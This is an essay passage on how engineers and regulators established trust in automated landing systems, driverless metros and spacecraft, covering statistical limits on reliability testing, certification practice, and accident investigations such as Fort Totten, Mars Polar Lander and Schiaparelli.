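For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with a failure probability of p would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

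n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same rule works for hours if the failure rate is constant.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| One failure in 50 million hours | 150 million hours, or 17,000 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per landing, as for touching down too short | 3 million landings |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, as for a catastrophic failure in an airliner | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |
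| 10⁻¹² per hour, the theoretical figure for line 14's processor | 3 trillion hours, or 340 million years |

Conversely, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability. If every landing went well, the 100 test landings that airliner manufacturers typically fly would support a limit of about 3%, and the 60 that the altered Tu-154 made for Buran would support about 5%. Buran's single flight rules out only a failure probability above 95%. A shuttle that crashed on half its landings would have had an even chance of the same success. Even if none of the Trident's 50,000 automatic landings in service had gone dangerously wrong, they would support a limit 600 times higher than the British target of one fatal accident in ten million.

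These are the best cases. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed from 3/p to about 4.7/p. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A hundred landings at one airport in calm weather are closer to one landing repeated than to a hundred independent trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can significantly change the result.

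### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take about 114 years. To distinguish this system reliably from one ten times as likely to fail, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

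Testers also fix the errors they find and might extrapolate from the improvement, but the remaining bugs can be too rare to find in practice. Butler and Finelli of NASA extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs from one program cut its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. Each correction reduced it about fourfold on average. At that pace, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but the 23rd bug would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. Finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

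Debugging has diminishing returns because the errors that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found this pattern in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

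Faster testing helps with systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement takes 1.3 years of testing. An aircraft's flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time.

Voting between separately written programs does not avoid the problem either, because someone has to measure how often the programs fail together. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. There is a more than 90% chance that a century of testing would show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would calculate a risk about 300 times too low.

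Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting much lower reliability or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither appealing.

### Even odds of another clean run

The 95% in the 3/p rule describes how seldom a bad system would pass the test, not the probability that a system which has passed will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability using Bayesian statistics, which starts with an observer's beliefs and adjusts them to fit the evidence.

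They first considered an observer who thinks every possible failure rate is equally likely. A system with failure rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt₀) of running for t₀ hours without a failure. After seeing such a run, the observer gives each rate a probability density of t₀e^(−λt₀), so high rates now seem unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over these rates gives

probability of another t hours without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t).

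If the planned use, t, is as long as the failure-free test, t₀, the chance of completing it without a failure is ½. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should expect even odds of another 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of another million. For a 95% chance of success, the test would have to run without a failure for 19 times as long as the planned use.

This result requires a constant failure rate, a test with no failures and an observer with those starting beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini themselves called the beliefs "rather unrealistic". The observer thinks a rate between 100 and 101 failures an hour is as likely as one between zero and one, which is too pessimistic for a finished product. If the observer instead treats each power of ten as equally likely, which might seem more natural, the calculation gives no usable answer unless the system has failed at least once.

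They therefore also considered observers who already had some confidence in the system. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving another million hours. In one example where this holds, the observer already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

An observer might get this confidence from the developers' record. But if a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no other information about it, the probability that it succeeds again is

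(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the next project is like the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

Littlewood and Strigini did not consider the 10⁻⁹ limit absurd, because even a rate this low adds up over a large fleet. The limit can be sensible even if nobody can demonstrate that a system meets it. They suggested designing the wider system so that it doesn't have to rely so heavily on software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure, and separate safety equipment has to provide the rest of the required reliability.

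### What engineers used instead

Physical models let engineers learn more from each test than whether it succeeded. Under the 3/p rule, a landing in the middle of the touchdown zone and one at its edge are equal successes, but engineers can also measure where each plane touched down and compare that with a simulation. Physical behaviour also usually changes gradually. An autopilot that lands well in crosswinds of 10 and 20 knots will probably land well at 15, so a few flights can support predictions about many others. Software can behave very differently on nearly identical inputs. For example, Ariane 5's guidance program could convert the number 32,767 correctly but would shut down at 32,768.

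For hardware, engineers can also combine the known failure rates of components to estimate the failure rate of the whole system. A thousand relays of the same type, working in other equipment for a year, provide nearly 9 million hours of evidence. The estimate depends on an accurate diagram of how the parts interact, and it normally leaves out design mistakes.

Manufacturers can also make small changes to a proven product and test the changed part. Such a test is persuasive if the part affects the rest of the product in simple ways. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that in some large, much-repaired programs, a correction eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

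The FAA accepts service experience from other aircraft if the applicant shows that it is valid for the new installation. It may also accept a calculated failure rate up to three times higher than 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, although applicants must justify their assumptions and data.

### Confidence without a failure rate

None of these methods works well for complex software, so the FAA accepts evidence about how carefully people developed it. The main guidelines are DO-178, which the aviation industry and regulators wrote together. Littlewood and Strigini quote a 1992 draft in which the drafters said they had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining software errors and found none they could trust enough. So they set no numerical limit.

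Instead, DO-178 sets objectives for the developers. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) counts 71 for Level A, which covers software that could cause a catastrophe, and 26 for Level D, where the consequences are minor. For example, developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an autopilot begins the flare only if the aircraft is below 15 metres, the altimeter is working and the aircraft is lined up with the runway. These conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three true, and one with each condition false in turn.

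Four successful tests do not show how often the program will fail. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British authority that certified the Airbus A320, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

Rushby and colleagues offer an explanation of why the approach can still justify confidence. The purpose of the extra work is to make it more likely that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If q is that probability, and f is the chance of failure on each flight if there is a fault, then

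probability of n flights without failure = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

If q is 0.99, the chance of avoiding failure never falls below 99%, however many flights the fleet makes. For a system with a failure rate above zero, that chance keeps shrinking toward zero as the flights add up. An engineer who is confident that a program has no dangerous fault therefore doesn't need to know its failure rate.

The difficulty is finding q. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for their estimates, or counting past systems that had never shown such a failure, and acknowledged that both methods had weaknesses. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, justifying 99% would take 98 past programs, all of them fault-free. Someone would also have to establish that those programs had no faults, not just that none had appeared yet.

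### Assuming the worst about the remaining doubt

The calculation also needs an estimate of f, and engineers seldom have grounds for one. With conservative Bayesian inference, they can state only the beliefs they can justify, then find the least favourable assumption consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad found a general solution for predicting failure-free operation.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault and assumes nothing about the other 10%. After k clean flights, the probability of m more is at least the smallest value, over all possible values of f, of

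[0.9 + 0.1(1 − f)^(k+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − f)^k].

The worst fault has an intermediate frequency, because a frequent one would probably have appeared in the first k flights and an extremely rare one would probably not appear in the next m.

| Further flights | Worst-case probability that none fails |
|---|---|
| As many as already flown | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Any number | At least 90% |

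The first row is much better than even odds because of the assessor's initial confidence. It also suggests how to introduce an aircraft gradually. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a new type may make about 1,000 flights before certification, but 100 million or more over the fleet's life. The test flights can justify only a limited period of service with a small fleet. If that period goes well, its flights help justify the next one, which can include more flights. If each period has ten times as many flights as all the earlier ones combined, the total grows from 1,000 to more than 100 million in five periods.

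This account of certification is more realistic than one requiring a 340,000-year test, but it provides much weaker assurance. For the first 10,000 flights after certification, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is about 7%. If each flight lasted an hour, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would limit that chance to 0.001%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that has since formalised this kind of step-by-step release for autonomous vehicles. More evidence does not always help much, particularly if conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean trials in a vehicle's new surroundings gave an assessor 84.4% confidence in its reliability. Adding 1,000 clean trials from its old surroundings raised this only to 89.9%. Further trials there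 would have made little difference, because the assessor's assumptions about how the two places compared limited how much confidence those trials could add.

### Do airliners owe their record to testing?

In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer argues that tests and models cannot establish the reliability that people expect of airliners. Each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer, and a test has to resemble the real world closely enough to include them. For example, the FAA tests engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, because frozen and thawed birds lose moisture. Experts still dispute which type of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

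Downer instead credits long experience with similar aircraft. Manufacturers kept the same basic design for decades, learned from accidents and adopted new technology slowly. Investigators of two Comet crashes in the 1950s found that metal fatigue had started at the corners of openings such as windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Later airliners had rounded windows. Military aircraft used computerised flight controls and composite materials for decades before manufacturers relied on them in airliners.

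This fits the statistics, since only a large fleet can accumulate billions of hours. But "the same basic design" can be read broadly or narrowly. Downer acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called the move to composites radical. If people judge a change to be small only after seeing that it was safe, the theory is hard to test.

Concorde is a better test because everyone agrees it was new. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, with a different wing shape and materials that had to withstand unusual heat. It flew from 1976 without a fatal accident until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. The fleet made only about 50,000 flights in all, so even its clean record before the crash could not have shown that the accident rate was below about one in 17,000 flights. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. The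 evidence points that way, but one crash is a small sample. An aircraft with a true rate of one crash in 500,000 flights would have about a 10% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

Anyone who relies on a long service record also assumes that the manufacturer keeps building the aircraft properly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this an avoidable error, unlike the obscure ones that tests and models miss, and sees it as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened.

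Paris's line 14 suggests that achieving reliability may take less time than demonstrating it. Its proved safety software was new, although the engineers had gained experience with proof from SACEM. The software needed no correction in its first 18 years. If 20 trains ran for 20 hours a day, they ran for about 2.6 million hours in total over those years. By the 3/p rule, this supports an upper limit of about one dangerous software failure per 900,000 hours, which is roughly a thousand times higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

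## Who had to be convinced, and what convinced them?

Testing could not show that automatic landing systems or driverless trains met their safety targets. Regulators approved them anyway, crews agreed to use them, and passengers rode in them. These groups had different concerns. Regulators had to be able to defend their approval, pilots and cosmonauts wanted to keep some control, and train drivers wanted to keep their jobs. Passengers mostly had to take someone else's word that the system was safe.

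### Approval before fixed rules

The Air Registration Board published the standards that every British aircraft had to meet, but in 1968 these still did not cover blind landing. Mayes (1968) explains in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for it existed only as technical notes and working drafts, because the Board did not want to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation. The Board had already let Tridents use the automatic flare with passengers aboard, before it had settled these rules.

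This was sensible while engineers were still trying different designs. A detailed rule based on the Trident's three channels could have excluded the VC10's two monitored autopilots. But drafts are harder for outsiders to examine, and industry helped shape the Board's thinking. Elliott's engineers, for example, sent the Board their paper on reliability in 1960. Mayes worked for Smiths, which built the Trident's system and benefited from flexible rules.

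### Judging the engineers

Even detailed rules require judgement. The FAA's bird tests, for example, require the birds to hit the engine's most vulnerable point at 200 knots. Critics want a faster test, since aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, because 200 knots gives the worst combination of angle and weight of bird striking each blade. The American airline pilots' union doubts this. The people best able to settle the matter know the blades well, and most of them work for the manufacturer.

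The discussion paper *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009; its argument also appears in *Trust and technology*) describes how the FAA deals with this problem by appointing experienced engineers who work for the manufacturers. These engineers, called designees, check designs and oversee tests on the FAA's behalf. There were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff in 1980, and 11 by 1992. In 1993, congressional auditors concluded that designees did 90 to 95% of the regulatory work. The FAA delegated almost all the checking of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough to suggest tests or judge the results.

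Downer argues that the FAA replaces a technical question with a social one. Because it cannot check every calculation, it finds out which engineers are competent, honest and respected by their colleagues. Other regulators do the same. One who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the same organisation could contain both good teams and teams "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". Assessment under the DO-178 software guidelines also depends on how carefully people worked.

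A designee must report problems to the FAA while drawing a salary from the manufacturer. The obvious objection is that this invites regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Defenders reply that manufacturers also want to avoid crashes. After several DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy more, and the American airline TWA ran full-page advertisements saying it owned no DC-10s.

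That reply is only partly convincing. A manufacturer whose future depends on a new aircraft also wants to finish it on time, and engineers are rarely the most impartial judges of their own work. Downer considers the criticism largely moot, because a regulator with the same knowledge as the manufacturers would have to duplicate much of the industry. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make the arrangement safe, and it makes it more important to choose designees carefully and protect those who report problems. Independent assessors of AI companies, discussed in a later section, also depend on the companies for access and information.

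Relying on the same experts can create a common-cause failure among people, because the regulator may adopt a mistaken assumption that those experts share. Downer's example is the definition of a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. About 80% of American airline accidents are survivable, meaning that the impact itself need not kill the people aboard. Yet campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats have struggled to persuade a regulator that concentrates on preventing crashes.

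### What pilots kept

Airline pilots stayed in the cockpit, with their instruments and the ability to disconnect the autopilot. Designers also had to earn the pilots' confidence, so Elliott set a much stricter limit on false disconnections of the VC10's autopilots than Howard thought safety required.

Buran's designers also had to persuade test pilots. In *Three landing approaches*, a Pravda report from seven weeks before the orbital flight, Tarasov (1988) gives the engineers' case for automatic landing: the crew might be unfit to fly, and fog or a dust storm might cover the runway while the ship was in orbit. Tarasov also mentions disputes among the professionals and compares them with many pilots' earlier distrust of the hydraulic controls that replaced simple cables.

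The ship kept a manual mode and a combined one, in which the pilot monitored the automatic system and could take over immediately. Bachurin kept a hand near the stick during automatic approaches in the analogue. His colleague's rescue of the diving Tu-154 had shown him why this was necessary. The pilots accepted automatic landing after supervising it themselves and seeing it go wrong.

### Cosmonauts and designers

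Cosmonauts had much less say over their first spacecraft than American astronauts had over theirs. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, compares the control panels of Vostok, which carried Yuri Gagarin in 1961, and the American Mercury. Vostok had four switches and 35 indicators, while Mercury had 56 switches and 76 indicators. In an emergency, the only things a cosmonaut could do by hand were turn the spacecraft to the right angle and fire the engine that brought it down.

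Soviet designers said that their powerful rockets could lift enough spare automatic equipment to make manual control unnecessary. Cosmonauts blamed the reliance on automation on rocket engineers who had never worked with pilots. Gerovitch finds both explanations incomplete, since designers needed the spare equipment partly because the parts were unreliable, and some leading designers came from aviation. Vostok's designers had won approval for it by promising that it could double as an automatic spy satellite. It therefore had to be able to fly without anyone aboard, and engineers added manual controls only after designing the automatic ones.

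One purpose of the manual controls was to reassure the cosmonaut. But officials worried about how a person would behave in orbit, so designers locked the controls and put the combination in a sealed envelope on board. Two people separately told Gagarin the combination before launch, so that he would not lose time opening the envelope in an emergency.

In March 1965 the crew of Voskhod 2 needed the manual controls to get home because an error in the automatic system's mathematical model made it treat working thrusters as broken and shut them down. Designers had moved the manual controls to the side of the cabin to make room for other equipment, so the commander had to lie across both seats to reach them while his crewmate held him in place. They then lost 30 to 40 seconds returning to their seats before firing the engine. At nearly 8 kilometres per second, a 40-second delay moves the landing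 point by about 300 kilometres. They came down in a forest and spent two nights in the snow.

Investigators criticised the cabin layout and faulted the crew for leaving their seats, but they dropped both criticisms from the final report as part of a bargain. Such reports are poor evidence of whether people or machines are more reliable.

### Who should dock the spacecraft?

Control over docking, in which a spacecraft joins another craft in orbit, changed hands several times after failures:

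| Flight | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, 1968 | The cosmonaut failed to approach the target by hand | The next pilot practised 800 dockings in a simulator, then succeeded by hand |
| Soyuz 15, 1974 | The automatic system misjudged the distance and nearly hit a space station | Pilots took responsibility for the last 200 to 300 metres |
| Soyuz 25, 1977 | The crew failed to dock by hand | Automatic docking became normal, with manual control as a backup |

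A single failed flight is weak evidence of whether a person or a machine will fail less often, but the causes of the failures were more informative. The Soyuz 25 crew reached the station at an angle they had never seen in the simulator, mistook the docking port for the station's underside and turned away. Better training could have addressed this confusion without taking control from the pilots.

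Politics affected the conclusions too. After Soyuz 15, officials reprimanded the crew for not shutting down the automatic system. An American spacecraft was due to dock with a Soyuz the following year, and the Americans had asked for an explanation, so it was more convenient to blame the cosmonauts than the equipment. Gerovitch argues that the designers had made the crew passive observers, who were then unready to take over. In 1982, NASA's shuttle commander had similar trouble when he took control late.

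A manual mode is also of limited use without permission to use it. In October 1969, Soyuz 7 and Soyuz 8 were about 1,000 metres apart when the automatic approach system failed. While the cosmonauts waited for controllers to give them permission to continue by hand, the ships drifted 3,000 metres apart, too far for a manual approach.

The dispute extended to who should fly. The design bureau wanted to send its own engineers into space, while the Air Force wanted to keep the job for its pilots. They compromised on a typical Soyuz crew of a military pilot as commander, a civilian engineer and a third person from either side. Many of the engineers favoured more automation, partly because it reduced the training they would need, so careers were also at stake in the arguments about the safety of manual control.

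### Why astronauts won more control

American astronauts had more influence than Soviet cosmonauts. Both groups asked for manual control of their backup parachutes. Gerovitch describes in *Construction of the Soviet Cosmonaut* how the cosmonauts' proposal failed, whereas Mercury astronauts could release the backup parachute themselves.

One reason was professional background. The historian David Mindell writes in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* that test pilots were by then trained in engineering as well as flying, and worked to collect data. NASA chose its first astronauts from among them, while the first cosmonauts were young fighter pilots with less experience and little engineering education. Another reason was the purpose of the Moon programme. President Kennedy had promised to land a man there, so an uncrewed landing would not have been enough.

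Mindell's *Digital Apollo* recounts that in each of the six Moon landings, the commander took over from the automatic mode and landed with a hand on the stick. He still relied on the computer, which turned the stick's movements into commands for the thrusters. The landings showed that an astronaut and the computer could land together, but not whether the automatic mode could have landed by itself.

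The Soviet lunar lander completed three successful uncrewed automatic tests in Earth orbit, but nobody flew it by hand, so the programme never showed whether manual control would work. The Soviet Union and the United States each collected evidence mainly about the kind of control they already preferred.

### Drivers and passengers

Train drivers had more to lose than pilots, because the last step in automating a metro removes them from the train. A low accident rate does not remove the objection that they will lose their jobs. London Underground unions have opposed driverless trains, citing both jobs and safety, and every Underground train still has an operator. When RATP automated Paris's line 1, it moved the drivers to other lines or other work instead of dismissing them.

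Gradual conversion makes this easier. Railway Technology's *Paris launches driverless trains on metro line 1* reports that RATP began with eight driverless trains running alongside trains with drivers, and planned to add two each month. Railway Gazette describes a similar mixed period on line 4. During these periods, engineers could observe the new trains in service, and the operator could retrain staff before it needed fewer drivers.

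Parisian passengers had decades to get used to automation. According to RATP Group's *Automated metros* (2026), the operator first tested it in 1952. By 1979, automatic systems drove trains on 90% of the network, with staff aboard. By the time line 14 opened without drivers in 1998, most regular passengers had therefore already ridden trains that largely drove themselves.

RATP Group reports in a promotional brochure that line 1's regularity rose from 79% to 98% after conversion, and that 96.5% of line 14's passengers were satisfied with its punctuality in a 2024 survey. These figures don't measure whether passengers felt safe, and without a survey from before line 14 opened, they can't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Still, passengers can see whether a train is late but can't check a proof or a failure rate, so good service probably did more than any safety argument to make driverless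 trains seem normal.

Regulators also simplify what they tell the public. In 1990 an FAA official told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA assured the Senate that an airline the agency called safe was safe, with "no gray area". Downer would prefer more candour, since the public has a legitimate interest in knowing how much a regulator relies on manufacturers. But he acknowledges that privacy helps experts make difficult compromises without worrying about press coverage.

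### The steps they took

All four kinds of vehicle gained authority in steps, but none followed the full sequence exactly. Economic pressure could speed up a step or reverse one, as when the VC10's operator cut back automatic landings to save money. The brackets in the table give the main reason for each move, although motives were often mixed.

| Step | Trident | Buran | Metros in London and Paris | Deep Space 1's Remote Agent |
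|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without authority in service | Test landings without passengers (evidence) | Simulations and equipment tests (evidence) | Experiments before regular automatic service (evidence) | Ground testbeds (evidence) |
| Use under supervision | Automatic flare while pilots steered (evidence) | Analogue flights with pilots ready to take over (evidence) | Operators in the cab; skipped on line 14, which opened without drivers (evidence in London, economics on line 14) | Two-day run with an off switch (evidence and schedule) |
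| Narrow limits | Fair weather, then moderate fog (evidence) | Part of the final glide, one control channel at a time (evidence) | Four trains on a short section in London (evidence) | Skipped: managers dropped the 12-hour run (schedule) |
| Wider limits | Thicker fog (evidence and the cost of disruption) | Approaches begun too high, too fast or off course (evidence) | The whole Victoria line (evidence and economics) | Skipped: the experiment ended |
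| Supervision withdrawn | Skipped: pilots stayed | Orbital flight without a crew, though pilots had never supervised the upper part of the descent (evidence and crew safety) | Skipped on the Victoria line; completed on Paris's line 1 (economics) | Skipped: controllers could still stop it |

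## When was the trust misplaced?

An automatic system could still be unsafe after it was approved. Equipment aged, crews used it in conditions its designers had not intended, and rare events exposed mistaken assumptions. Engineers and regulators learned this from failures on metros, in airliners and on Mars, including some in systems that had worked for decades.

### Trains that did not stop

In 1993 a driverless train on Osaka's New Tram hit the buffer at Suminoe Park station, injuring more than 200 people. The news website grape Japan mentions a malfunction but does not explain it.

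Investigators explained a similar accident more fully. In 2019 a driverless train leaving the Shin-Sugita terminus in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer, injuring 17 of the 25 passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2021) concluded that the train had probably lost the signal telling it which way to go, because of a fault in a cable. The motor controller still had the previous direction in its memory and used that, whereas a Victoria line train applied its brakes when it lost its signal.

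The Washington Metro treated a missing signal as a reason to stop. Its track circuits send an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver loses it and the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect. The dangerous fault is one that lets a signal reach the receiver while a train is in the section.

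This happened near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that the circuit's electronics had begun to oscillate, producing a false signal that resembled the real one. When a train stopped on that section, the system no longer detected it. The system commanded the train behind, which was driving itself, to run at 55 mph (89 km/h). The trains collided about 48 seconds later, killing nine people, including the operator of the second train. She had pressed the emergency brake, but *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, a forum thread that reproduces the NTSB's findings, notes that she could not have stopped in time once the other train came into full view.

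The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days, since a crew replaced one of its components. The trains had coasted through the section until the next circuit detected them. If one passed every six minutes for 18 hours a day, about 900 would have crossed safely. A collision required a train to stop with its whole length inside the faulty section, which happened when traffic ahead slowed one down.

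WMATA, the agency that runs the metro, had already dealt with this kind of failure. In June 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Each time, the operator of the following train saw the danger and stopped, about 15 metres short the first time and 6 metres the second. WMATA's engineers then introduced a better test, in which technicians imitated a train's wheels in the middle of a circuit as well as near its end. They also wrote a program to search the records for trains that the system had stopped detecting. It flagged any section that became free less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, since no real train could clear it so quickly.

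The better test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Managers said staff ran the search program regularly, but WMATA had no records of this. The control room's computer also raised an alarm whenever the circuit gave a false reading, but WMATA had classified these alarms as minor, so the computer deleted them automatically.

A long record without accidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody checks how often the equipment fails without causing one. Records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988, 17 years before the near-collisions. Investigators tested its old components and found the same oscillation as in the 2009 crash. ISHN's *System safety glitches contributed to fatal DC Metrorail crash* (2009) reports that the NTSB issued nine recommendations, six of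 them urgent, within three months of the crash. The NTSB's final report also addressed six other transit systems that used the same equipment.

### Two Mars landers that shut down their engines

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it arrived on 3 December 1999. The lander was designed to send no data during its descent, so investigators had to work out the cause from its design and from tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists seven plausible explanations but expresses little doubt about the most probable, that the engines shut down too early.

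The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a sensor that the software read every 10 milliseconds. Two positive readings in a row counted as touchdown. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could set off a sensor briefly. If a false signal lasts d milliseconds, and d is between 10 and 20, the chance that it covers two readings is

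(d − 10)/10.

A signal of 12 milliseconds therefore has a 20% chance of counting as a touchdown, and a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always counts. In two tests, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander under Mars-like conditions. The longest false signal lasted 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other, so the engines would have shut down early both times.

The software was supposed to ignore the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground. It did wait until then to act on them, but it stored the earlier false signal. At 40 metres, it checked that no sensor was stuck on. The jolt was long over, so the sensors appeared healthy, and the software accepted the stored touchdown and stopped the engines. The lander was descending at 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

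√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned speed.

JPL's review board traced the mistake to a missing requirement. The system requirements included a rule against using the sensor data too early, but engineers left it out of the software requirements, so nobody tested it. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

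An engineer found the fault by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. The fix was one line of code that cleared the stored signal. JPL's board also recommended that the next lander transmit data during its descent.

The European Space Agency's (ESA) Schiaparelli lander did transmit during its descent in October 2016, so investigators could reconstruct its crash in detail. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) describes how the lander swung under its newly opened parachute, turning faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to indicate this, and while the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was still turning at the sensor's maximum rate. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which even at 200 degrees per second would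 have put the software's estimate of the lander's orientation off by only 3 degrees. The flag lasted much longer, and the error grew to about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The software then used this angle to convert the radar's distance to the ground into a height:

height = distance × cos(angle).

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give a height of −3.9 kilometres. The software detected that the radar and the navigation data disagreed. Its designers had expected any disagreement to come from the radar, but they also knew that the lander could not land without the radar. The software therefore accepted the radar data after five seconds and kept the wrong angle. Since the lander appeared to be underground, the software released the parachute and stopped the thrusters after three seconds, and the lander fell 3.7 kilometres.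 ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds.

Other measurements on board could have exposed the error. For instance, the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible with the lander upside down. Tolker-Nielsen recommends that later missions run simple checks, such as rejecting a negative height or a fall of 3.7 kilometres in one second.

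But the engineers had not expected the sensor to reach its limit, because their simulation left out some of the ways a parachute moves at supersonic speed. Running the simulation more times would not have corrected this omission. A more detailed NASA model predicted many cases in which the sensor would be overwhelmed. A constant shortage of money also contributed, because it had led the project to give up its backup electronics, and schedule pressure then encouraged shortcuts in how the lander handled faults.

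### Two automatic approaches

On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 began an automatic landing at Munich in Category I conditions, the mildest category of low visibility. The airport was not keeping other aircraft away from the landing beam, as it would have in thicker fog, and an airliner taking off ahead disturbed the beam just before the 777 touched down.

The 777 veered left. According to *B773, Munich Germany, 2011*, the crew had planned an automatic go-around for such a case, but tried it only after touchdown, which had disabled the function. They neither increased thrust by hand nor disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft ran off one side of the runway, crossed to the other side and stopped. In its *Investigation Report*, Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, recorded crop damage but no injuries and classed the event as a serious incident.

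AeroInside's *Singapore B773 at Munich on Nov 3rd 2011, runway excursion* (2018) reports that the first immediate cause the BFU listed was the crew's decision to land automatically without the necessary conditions on the ground. The autopilot could not detect whether the airport was protecting the beam, so people had to enforce that operating limit. In this respect the automatic landing was less well protected than it would have been in worse weather. AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots* reports that the BFU recommended refresher training on the rules and simulator practice with beam disturbances.

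The approach of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 ended much worse. As the Boeing 737 descended through about 2,000 feet (600 metres), one of its two radio altimeters suddenly failed and gave a height of −8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The autothrottle, which relied on that altimeter, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide slope, and the aircraft lost speed. The crew increased thrust only after a warning, just below 500 feet (150 metres), that the aircraft was about to stall, which was too late to prevent a crash. Four crew members and five passengers died.

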